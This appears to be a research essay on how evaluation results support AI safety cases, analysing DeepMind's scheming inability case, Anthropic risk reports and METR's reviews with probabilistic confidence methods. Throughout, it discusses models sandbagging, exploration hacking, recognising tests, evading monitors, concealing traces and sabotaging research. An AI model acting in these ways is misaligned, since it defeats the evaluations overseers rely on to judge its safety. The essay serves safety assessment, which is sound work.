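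The difference is especially important for situational awareness. Some of it comes from training, such as general knowledge of how companies test AI models. The rest can come from the system, through an instruction that describes the model's role, a retrieved document, or the output of a tool. A model that could not work out a fact about its surroundings in a test might read that fact in the company's documentation. The reviewers therefore reject the idea that a model either has situational awareness or doesn't. DeepMind's argument would be stronger if it applied to the model together with the information it will have.

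Memory also undermines the statistics. The upper bound on a model's success rate after 50 failures assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is reasonable if each attempt starts afresh. But a deployed agent that keeps notes could learn from its first 50 failures and might be far more likely to succeed on the next attempt. Measuring this effect would require a test that lets the agent keep its notes.

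The system can also make a model less dangerous, because a monitor may stop the model or the model may lack permission to do damage. A developer can use these restrictions in a control argument. An inability argument has to hold without safeguards, so the developer should run the tests with the components that add ability, such as the tools, memory and documents of the intended deployment, and without those that block harm, such as monitors. If the developer plans several deployments, it could test the one that gives the model the most help, though one with fewer tools and better documents might be more dangerous than it looks.

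### What a safety case could claim, and for how long

None of these studies would let a developer claim that a low test score shows inability in general. A similar study of the developer's own test could support a limited claim, such as "Specialists reviewed 59 randomly chosen failures by this version of the model, running with these tools and this memory, and judged that none would have worked against a real target." A substitution argument could use this as a measured side claim, but it would still need a reason to think that the test tasks are no harder than the real ones, since reviewing failed attempts can't reveal an easier route that nobody tested.

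Evidence that a model lacks an ability goes out of date quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete freelance projects, such as architecture and animation, from start to finish. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, doubling about every three months. If a dangerous ability improved at the same pace, it would more than double during the four months for which DeepMind expected its safety case to hold. Growth from such a low starting point can look more dramatic than it is, but inability arguments rely on low starting points.

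Other tests have also become too easy for the best models. Between May and July 2026, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had got wrong, and by November the best models answered nearly all of them. Some of the trial models were small, so this partly reflects the difference between small and large models. Epoch dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that models are quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research and development, and that evaluators find these skills increasingly difficult to measure.

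Studies of transfer also take time, so they tend to describe models that developers have already replaced. METR published its comparison with maintainers in March 2026, and the newest model in it dated from September 2025. The relationship between test results and real work may hold for a while after individual scores go out of date, but b is likely to rise as models improve, because more of their failures will be near misses that a small change to the task or the tools would turn into successes. The evidence would then weaken as models approached the dangerous level.

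A fixed expiry date for test results works poorly, because a new tool can matter more than the passing of several months. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend stating conditions that trigger a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in measured ability or a change in where the company uses the model. For a claim based on failed attempts, a sensible trigger would be the first attempt that was scored as a failure but that specialists, on review, think would have worked.

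## How strongly the evidence supports the claim

A developer can justify every link from a test record to a safety claim and still not know how strongly the test supports the claim. A high probability that the claim is true, given the result, doesn't show that the support is strong, because the probability may have been high before anyone ran the test. Suppose a model can do nothing except translate weather reports. If it fails a hacking test, its developer can be almost certain that it can't hack into a power station. But the developer was almost certain of that before the test, so the result adds very little evidence.

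### Measuring the strength of evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend weighing evidence with a confirmation measure, a formula for how much an item of evidence favours a claim over its negation. The formula uses P(e | c), the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e | not c), the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

- **Good's measure** is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, P(e | c) ÷ P(e | not c). It comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War. It is zero when the evidence is equally likely either way, and negative when the evidence counts against the claim.
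- **The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure**, from 1952, is [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] ÷ [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]. It runs from −1 to 1.
- **The simple difference** is P(c | e) − P(c), the probability of the claim after seeing the evidence (the posterior) minus its probability before (the prior).

Suppose the claim is that a model can't break into company networks, and the evidence is that it failed a test. A model without the ability would fail 90% of the time and pass the rest by luck. The table compares a hard test, which a model with the ability would fail 60% of the time, with a fairer test, which it would fail only 10% of the time.

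| | Hard test | Fairer test |
|---|---|---|
| P(e \| c) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(e \| not c) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 9 |
| Good's measure (base-10 logarithm) | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Kemeny-Oppenheim measure | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Posterior if the prior is 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Simple difference | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Posterior if the prior is 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Simple difference | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Bayes' theorem gives the posterior odds by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. A prior of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, which the hard test raises to 13.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.93. That figure is high mainly because the prior was high. A reader who started with a prior of 0.5 would reach only 0.60 on the same evidence.

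Good's measure and the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure always rank evidence in the same order, because both depend only on the likelihood ratio. The simple difference also depends on the prior. In the table, it is larger for an undecided reader of the hard test (0.10) than for a confident reader of the fairer one (0.09), although the fairer test is much better evidence. The simple difference is therefore a poor way to compare tests unless the prior is the same.

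Strong evidence can also leave a claim improbable. If earlier models in a family could already break into networks, a developer might give a new model only a 1% chance of lacking the ability. If the new model then failed the fairer test, that chance would rise to only about 8%. A fault in the test would still be a more likely explanation for the failure than a lack of ability.

For an inability argument, P(e | c) is usually close to 1, since a model without the ability will nearly always fail. The strength of the evidence then depends on P(e | not c), the chance that a capable model would fail too. Suppose a capable model would succeed at a task 30% of the time. Its chance of failing 50 times in a row through bad luck is about 1 in 56 million (0.7⁵⁰), so 50 failures would be overwhelming evidence if bad luck were the only way it could fail. But if there is also a 10% chance that something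 such as a broken grader or sandbagging would make a capable model fail every time, P(e | not c) is about 0.1. The likelihood ratio then cannot exceed about 10, however many attempts the developer adds.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a software example with invented numbers. Correct software has a 98.5% chance of passing its tests, and incorrect software has a 33% chance. The likelihood ratio is only about 3, yet software that passes is 99.5% likely to be correct, mainly because the prior was already 98.5%. The ratio is low partly because the test oracle may be poor. If engineers first have to confirm that the specification is testable, a good oracle becomes more likely, and the chance that incorrect software passes falls to 13%. The likelihood ratio rises to about 7.5, but the posterior rises only to 99.85%, so the posterior alone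 barely shows how much the test improved.

Evidence can support a claim without supporting everything that follows from it. Learning that a playing card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red is still 1 in 2. The same problem can arise with a claim such as "the model cannot hide its actions in our tests or in our offices". Low test scores make the whole claim more probable because they support the part about tests, even if they have no bearing on the part about offices. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require evidence for every part of such a claim.

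### When tests overlap

Eleven low scores look like much stronger evidence than one. They are, unless the tests could all mislead for the same reason. From the rules of probability, Bloomfield and Rushby derive a formula for what a second item of evidence, e₂, adds to a first, e₁:

P(c | e₁, e₂) ÷ P(c | e₁) = P(e₂ | c, e₁) ÷ P(e₂ | e₁)

The left side is the factor by which e₂ raises the probability of the claim. The right side is largest when e₂ is unlikely given e₁ alone but likely if the claim is also true. If e₁ already makes e₂ almost certain, the factor is close to 1.

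Suppose a developer starts with a prior of 0.5 and runs the fairer test from the table. The model fails, and the probability that it lacks the ability rises to 0.9. The developer then runs another test with the same failure rates:

- **Independent tests.** The overall chance of a second failure is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The factor is 0.9 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.10, and the probability rises to 0.99.
- **Overlapping tests.** After one failure, a capable model would fail again 80% of the time, and a model without the ability 95% of the time. The overall chance of a second failure is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.935. The factor is about 1.02, and the probability rises only to 0.91.

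DeepMind's situational-awareness tests overlap heavily. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, nine of the eleven are variations on changing a configuration file, and the others involve repairing a broken tool or finding information in logs. If the eleven tests were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio would be about 86 (1.5¹¹). If the nine similar tests together provide only as much evidence as one, the combined ratio would be about 3.4 (1.5³).

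Bloomfield and Rushby advise adding evidence of a different kind from what has already been collected. Software that has passed many tests will probably pass the next one, so they suggest adding static analysis, which examines the code without running it. If an AI model has failed nine configuration tasks, a tenth would add little evidence. Training it on a correct demonstration and testing it again would add more, because a model that had failed on purpose would probably then succeed.

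### How the reviewers graded DeepMind's evidence

Two members of the team that reviewed DeepMind's scheming case asked, for each claim, whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They used five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. The grades describe the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the claim.

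| What the reviewers assessed | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy validity: do the tasks reasonably represent the ability? | Moderate | Weak |
| Benchmark performance: do the results robustly show that the model does badly on them? | Moderate | Moderate |
| Transfer: do the results show that the model lacks the ability that matters in deployment? | Weak | Weak |

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the support. In one, the model has to find an opportunity for subversion, remove the traces and avoid detection afterwards. In the other, it has to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system misses it. A model with top human-level stealth should do well at both. The reviewers gave less weight to a test in which the model tries to sabotage a person's decisions, because the result could also depend on how persuasive the model is or how rushed the person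 is.

The stealth tasks received a moderate grade even though the reviewers complained that DeepMind never explained why those tasks represent real scheming. The reviewers supplied their own explanation, that several tasks involve concealment and evading monitors. This shows that the tasks are relevant, but an inability argument also needs them to be no harder than real scheming. The explanation doesn't show that, so "moderate" seems generous.

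The reviewers did not publish numbers. They considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective and the tests too dependent on one another. The main disputes were about validity and transfer, which precise arithmetic would not settle. The reviewers found that the exercise made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs "were not directly useful".

One reason may be that nobody had defined the grades. If one reader takes "moderate" to mean a likelihood ratio of 3 and another 30, a prior of 0.5 becomes 0.75 for the first and 0.97 for the second. Nobody had decided how strong the evidence must be for deployment, either. The reasons behind the grades are more useful, since DeepMind can use them to decide which stealth tests to build on and which to replace.

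### How doubt accumulates up the argument

A safety case combines many claims, and small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the whole. Barrett and colleagues measured this on part of the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues. Its main claim is that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This rests on three lower claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more days, and the system goes offline within one more day. Each lower claim has a side claim, and so does the step that combines them, for a total of seven components.

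Barrett and colleagues tried two calculations that Bloomfield and Rushby then recommended. The product method multiplies the probabilities of the components. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus the probability, and subtracts the total from 1. To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, with equal confidence p in each component, the developer would need:

- **Product:** p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.3%
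- **Sum of doubts:** 1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p ≈ 99.3%

The two methods diverge when the inputs are less optimistic. Barrett and colleagues assumed probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three lower claims given their evidence, then allowed for doubts about the side claims. The product method gave about 20%, while the sum of doubts method gave zero because the doubts added up to more than 1. The inputs were only illustrative, so neither figure is a forecast. The product method assumes that the components are independent. The sum of doubts method does not, but it gives only a lower bound.

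A full safety case is much larger. With 100 components, each held with 99.3% confidence, the product is about 50%. Reaching 95% would require about 99.95% confidence in each component, and it is hard to imagine anyone justifying that figure for a claim about sandbagging.

Both methods also give lower scores to more thorough cases. The rebuilt version of DeepMind's comparison with humans has five side claims in its final step, and at 95% each their product is 77%. The original diagram omits these claims, so it would score higher despite having the same weaknesses. Bloomfield and Rushby allowed assessors to raise the result by hand to reward careful reasoning, but Barrett and colleagues objected that such adjustments are ad hoc. Comparing the totals of two cases is therefore unreliable unless the cases are written in similar detail.

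### Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 method

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either calculation for general use. They had concluded that the results were always very low at the top of a case and took little account of how its claims relate. Their new method has three stages:

1. Check that the argument is logically sound, and resolve every defeater or show that the risk it leaves is negligible.
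2. At the bottom of the argument, estimate the probability of each useful claim given the measured claim below it, and multiply by confidence in the side claim.
3. Work upwards. At each step, combine the lower claims with a formula that fits the way they relate, then multiply by confidence in the side claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the formulas with three lower claims at 90%, 85% and 80%:

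| How the lower claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the higher claim |
|---|---|---|
| They remove the same doubts in independent ways. | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |
| One removes every doubt that the others remove. | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem. | Average, weighted here at 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk | 86.5% |
| Each depends on the ones before it. | Multiply, using confidence in each claim given the earlier ones (here 90%, 89% and 95%) | 76.1% |
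| *Old product method* | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| *Old sum-of-doubts method* | Add the doubts and subtract from 1 | 55% |

The results range from 55% to 99.7%, so a reviewer should examine the choice of formula at least as closely as its inputs. DeepMind's argument needs only one of its two test suites to be right. Multiplying the doubts about each suite would overstate confidence in the argument if a single cause, such as sandbagging, could invalidate both. For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of which probabilities depend on which, drawn by hand for the specific case.

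The new method does not change the result for the seven-day claim, which remains about 20%. Staff can update the case only after someone detects the attack, and can take the system offline only after the update. Each lower claim therefore depends on the ones before it, so multiplying is the right calculation.

One problem with the method is that adding favorable evidence can lower the final confidence. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, engineers are 95% confident from testing that software contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis. Multiplying the doubts (5% × 10%) leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. The engineers are only 90% confident in the side claim that the two methods are adequately diverse, so the final figure is 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, although nothing in the static analysis counted against the software. If the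 side claim is false, testing still gives 95% confidence, so a better estimate is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99%.

Averaging is also risky when every part has to hold. Suppose a safety case covers ten hazards, with 90% confidence that the developer has dealt with each. The average is 90%, which is a reasonable estimate of the share of the risk removed if the hazards are equally serious. But if the doubts are independent, the probability that the developer has dealt with *all* ten, as the higher claim may require, is about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

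### The dispute over numerical confidence

Critics questioned numerical confidence long before AI safety cases existed. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such methods. Where they could, they reproduced the inventors' own examples and then changed the inputs, and for nine methods some of the results no longer made sense. They had no suitable worked example for the other three, so Bloomfield and Rushby overstate the finding when they write that all 12 can give implausible results.

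Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several of these counterexamples:

- **A hidden weakness.** An argument has 20 lower claims, of which 19 are well supported and one is very doubtful. Many methods still give high confidence in the conclusion.
- **Arbitrary divisions.** Two lower claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger one into ten claims at 95% each, the average rises to 90.9% with no new evidence.
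- **Insensitivity.** An argument that a system is safe depends on a complete list of hazards. When confidence in the list falls from 85% to 0.01%, confidence in safety falls only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method applies only to arguments that have already passed a logical check. An assessor would reject a very doubtful claim, such as a hazard list with 0.01% confidence, before calculating anything. Even without that check, the result for the hazard list would be almost zero, because their method multiplies by confidence in the side claim. They consider the arbitrary divisions contrived, since each smaller claim should deserve less confidence than the original. A simpler answer is to weight the claims, so that if the ten new claims share the weight of the one they replace, the average stays at 72.5%.

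The reply about hidden weaknesses works for extreme cases but not for moderate ones. An assessor might accept a claim at 70% as probably true. Averaging it with 19 claims at 99% gives 97.6%, and a reader could not tell from that figure that one hazard has a 30% chance of being uncontrolled. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby themselves called confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon. A developer who reports an average should also report the lowest figure.

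The logical check also limits how often anyone could use the method on AI. The reviewers of DeepMind's case did not calculate overall confidence, because the case still had unresolved defeaters. Most current AI safety cases would probably fail the check too. The check helps prevent misleading numbers, but it also leaves developers without a number for the cases they find hardest to judge.

Another approach separates a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) assigns each claim three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. An untested claim would have high uncertainty, while one with conflicting test results would have substantial belief and disbelief, although a single figure of 50% could describe either. In the paper's worked example, confidence in the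 top claim falls as confidence in one assumption falls, as it should. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such methods a poor fit for their approach because the methods assess logic, objections and strength all at once. The distinction would still be useful for DeepMind's claims about deployment, where the main problem is missing evidence.

These formulas don't include a method for choosing the initial probabilities. Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models play a panel of experts who revise their estimates over several rounds. Other people could rerun the process to check the estimates, but estimates that match could still be inaccurate, especially if the models share mistaken assumptions.

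Practitioners are mostly unconvinced by numerical methods. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who work with assurance cases. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods, and most often used peer review, searches for defeaters, and checklists. Their concerns about numerical methods included doubts that a nuanced judgement could be "reduced to a number". These opinions matter because a number that nobody trusts won't influence a decision, but they are weak evidence about whether the numbers are accurate. Graydon and Holloway made the same point about an earlier survey, in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that one numerical method would make assessments more accurate. The experts had seen a presentation about the method, but no data on how well it worked. Graydon and Holloway called for controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone relied on such methods to approve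 a critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby want numbers to supplement logical review, mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence would help most. They accept that numbers can mislead. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. Words can mislead too, as when people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure.

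They also show how confidence in an argument affects the estimate of risk:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

Here P is confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if the argument is right, and R₂ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in an inability argument, and the yearly chance of severe harm is 1 in 100,000 if the argument is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. The overall chance is then about 1 in 2,000. About 98% of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so reducing R₁ would barely lower the overall risk. Raising confidence to 99% would cut the overall risk by nearly 80%, and so would safeguards that reduced R₂ to 1 in 500. If the developer can't justify 99% confidence with the tests available, the safeguards may be the more realistic option.

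## What developers publish, and whether writing the argument down helps

AI companies publish most of their safety information in system cards, which describe a model and its test results at release, and risk reports, which argue that the danger from a company's models is acceptable. Full safety cases with a diagram are rarer, and many are researchers' sketches or templates for systems that nobody has deployed. A reader can test any of these documents by picking one result and checking whether the document explains why it supports the claim based on it.

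### A sketch with its gaps marked

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a notation that has a separate step for evidence incorporation. The sketch, written mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, concerns a future AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The company would train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning side. If honesty is the best strategy in this game, an agent that has learned to play well should be mostly honest.

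The argument depends on training being able to find that strategy in a realistic amount of time. As evidence, Buhl and colleagues cite a mathematical result that players' best strategies can be computed quickly in simpler games, which are small enough to write out as a table. They call this evidence weak, note that their own "game is not tabular", and add a defeater: a model may know things from experience that it could defend in a debate only with an enormous tree of arguments. The support is poor, but the link between the evidence and the claim is good, because a reader can see what the mathematicians proved, why it is relevant and where it stops applying.

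The sketch has two empty evidence boxes. One is for the claim that the main way training could go wrong is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this claim "mostly a hunch", and they conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques. A company with a launch date has more reason to put something in an empty box than they did, since they had no product to release.

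### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February covers, among other dangers, the possibility that AI automates research and development (R&D) and so speeds up dangerous technology. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe of this kind from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) makes it possible to follow the reasoning from the survey to the verdict:

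| Step | What it needs | METR's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Staff don't think Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, so it can't. | Staff who can judge this, and answers precise enough to use | People are poorly calibrated about AI's effect on their own work, and the answers were too coarse. |
| It can't replace an entry-level researcher, so it can't fully automate AI R&D. | A reason to think that full automation includes that job | None |
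| It can't automate AI R&D, so it can't automate R&D in other key fields. | A reason to think that AI R&D would be automated early | Anthropic called AI R&D an "early proxy" but gave no explicit argument. |
| It can't fully automate R&D, so the risk is low. | A reason to think that partial automation is not dangerous | AI that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress dramatically. |

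The key sentence about the survey was "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The 16 participants judged whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and the lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If they had all put the chance at 40%, their recorded answers would have been the same as if they had all put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage.

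Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of these conversations. Even without pressure, questioning only the people whose answers imply high risk is a problem, because it corrects mistakes in that direction and misses the opposite ones. One of the five also never directly answered the question, so the sentence should have counted 15 people instead of 16.

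This link is weak by the standard of the debate sketch. The sentence gets a measured claim slightly wrong, and the argument then takes three more steps with little explanation. METR thought the "early proxy" step was probably right but still wanted Anthropic to defend it, ideally with evidence comparing how early AI can automate work in different fields. The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case had asked for the same kind of argument about its stealth tests.

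METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had largely automated a dangerous field of science. In February, Anthropic couldn't have cited those months of use. So the conclusion was probably right, but the published evidence didn't establish it.

System cards can leave even more for the reader to work out. The executive summary of the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 described alignment risk as "low", but section 2.4 described it as "very low". In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary "to match Section 2.4". This was an editing slip, and Anthropic deserves credit for recording it. But a one-word rating is easy to get wrong because the word doesn't show which results it is based on. If the summary had given the main reason for the rating, a careful reader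 might have noticed which word fitted.

### Four reasons for one conclusion

By August the company had laid out more of its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month divides the argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims. One of them, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is a side claim in all but name. Among the others is the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". It has four supporting claims:

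- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with adversarially designed training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The specific training of these models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- It is unlikely given the results of the alignment assessment.

Each of the four supporting claims is weaker than the conclusion, so "very unlikely" depends on the four reasons adding to one another. As an illustration, "unlikely" could mean 20% and "somewhat unlikely" 35%, where each is the probability that a reader who began at 50% would assign after seeing that evidence alone. The odds are then 0.25, 0.54, 0.54 and 0.25. If the four kinds of evidence are independent, multiplying the odds gives about 0.018, or a probability just under 2%. But the combined probability stays near 20% if a model that hid its goals well would have produced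 all four kinds of evidence anyway.

These percentages are invented, but a reviewer would have to choose between figures like 2% and 20%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken the evidence from the alignment assessment, and also the evidence from experience with earlier models if those models recognised their tests too. Anthropic numbered its claims, so a reader can see which ones this doubt affects.

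The evidence is harder to see. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR received a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers move faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

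Outsiders can't examine the data, so they have to judge whether METR is competent and independent. METR helped by publishing a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and this is when readers most need to know why the reviewers chose one of them.

Not all reviewers get this much access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But when a company can veto reviews, readers of the published ones can't know whether it blocked others. METR has said it wants to limit companies to redacting sensitive information.

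### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to asking for the missing explanation. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter commit to evaluations with internal validity (the result supports the conclusion drawn about the test setting) and external validity (the result also holds outside that setting). They also commit to sending the EU's AI Office a report that justifies why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

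These commitments cover much of what DeepMind's diagram lacked. But they don't require a reason for each link, so a company could meet them with a general account of its testing methods and an overall verdict. The full reports go to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

American state laws require less. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows the California law. Neither law requires a developer to explain why a result supports a conclusion. SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a miscounted survey but probably not a proxy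 used without explanation.

Legislators may have been wise to stop there, because a law can require a section headed "justification" without ensuring that its contents are good, as Britain's experience with military aircraft shows.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In 2006, a Nimrod aircraft caught fire shortly after refuelling in the air and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had written the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that writing the safety case had become an exercise in paperwork and ticking boxes. BAE Systems handed the work over with about 40% of the hazards still "open" and 30% "unclassified", without making this clear to its customer.

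More detailed arguments would not have fixed this, because the people writing them already believed the conclusion. The unfinished entries showed that nobody had dealt with those hazards, much like the empty boxes in the debate sketch. But such a record helps only if someone with the authority to ground the aircraft reads it.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias because they require engineers to show that a system is safe. She would instead have engineers try to show that the system is *unsafe* by working out how accidents could happen, and then change the design to prevent them.

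The objection about confirmation bias is serious when a developer writes a safety case for its own model shortly before release, but less so when other people try to refute the case. People who search for defeaters are trying to show that the argument fails, and the team that reviewed DeepMind's case started from the position that the system was not safe to deploy. Leaving out the argument doesn't remove confirmation bias either, because the bias can already be in the evidence. Anthropic told staff at the start of its survey that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and one table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could have nudged people towards low answers.

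Explicit arguments also take time to review. METR started its official review of the February section on 6 March and published it two months later, on 8 May. The review applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by then.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. He is partly right, since a team that spends a month polishing a diagram could have spent it running the stealth tests with better tools. But the team would still need to know which evidence to collect, and a few lines of argument are often enough to find out. For example, it takes a minute to write down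 that Anthropic's conclusion depends on AI R&D being automated early, and doing so shows that a comparison across fields would be more useful than a seventeenth survey response.

### Faults that readers found

The best evidence for making safety arguments explicit is that people find mistakes in them. In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues examined three real safety cases, for a nuclear waste repository and two European air traffic programmes. They found fallacious reasoning in all three and used it to build a taxonomy of fallacies for authors and reviewers. Such faults would be much harder to find in a collection of test reports with only a verdict attached. The study can't show that decisions improved, and the people who wrote the three cases hadn't noticed the fallacies themselves, so the benefit came from having someone else read the arguments.

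METR's work on the February report had a visible effect of this kind. METR told Anthropic about the miscounted response and expected the company to correct it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR had likewise found the evidence generally clear but asked for more analysis in places. Neither example shows that a decision about a model changed. METR agreed with the February report's conclusion on R&D, and Opus 4.6 was already in use.

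Accident figures are also hard to interpret. Britain's offshore accidents fell sharply after the industry adopted safety cases, but after Piper Alpha the government also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, and companies changed their equipment and working practices. Nobody can tell how much of the fall came from writing arguments.

A recent failure at Anthropic suggests what a written side claim might catch. The company runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's disclosure that these filters did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

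Even a thorough test of the filters could not have revealed this. To get from "the filters block harmful requests" to "the filters protect our models", Anthropic needed the side claim that the filters run on all the traffic. Someone looking for evidence of that could have compared the number of exchanges the filters had checked with the total, though someone who wrote the side claim down might have cited a design document instead. After the discovery, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the models. This is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 rarely misses a harmful transcript, which is another side claim.

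A controlled trial could provide stronger evidence than any of these examples. Researchers could plant known faults, such as a broken grader or a baseline of beginners, in a set of evaluation reports and give half the reviewers an explicit argument along with the report. If those reviewers found more of the faults and more often refused to approve the flawed models, developers would have a good reason to spend time writing the argument down.

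### Criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, object to AI safety cases for nearly the opposite reason to Greenblatt's. They think AI researchers have borrowed the name and the diagrams of safety cases and left out most of the practice. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start a safety case early in a system's development, base it on a list of hazards, and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly write theirs after training, to justify a release.

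Feakins and colleagues compare AI safety cases with those for aircraft. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one part of the argument. In an AI safety case, the developer tends to argue that a model is safe because it tested the model and could not find a problem. Feakins and colleagues warn that such documents could become "paper safety", an exercise in approving what the company had already decided.

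They also criticize the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues for going directly from evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two. Other people have made the same complaint about evidence incorporation in a different document, which suggests that the fault is common.

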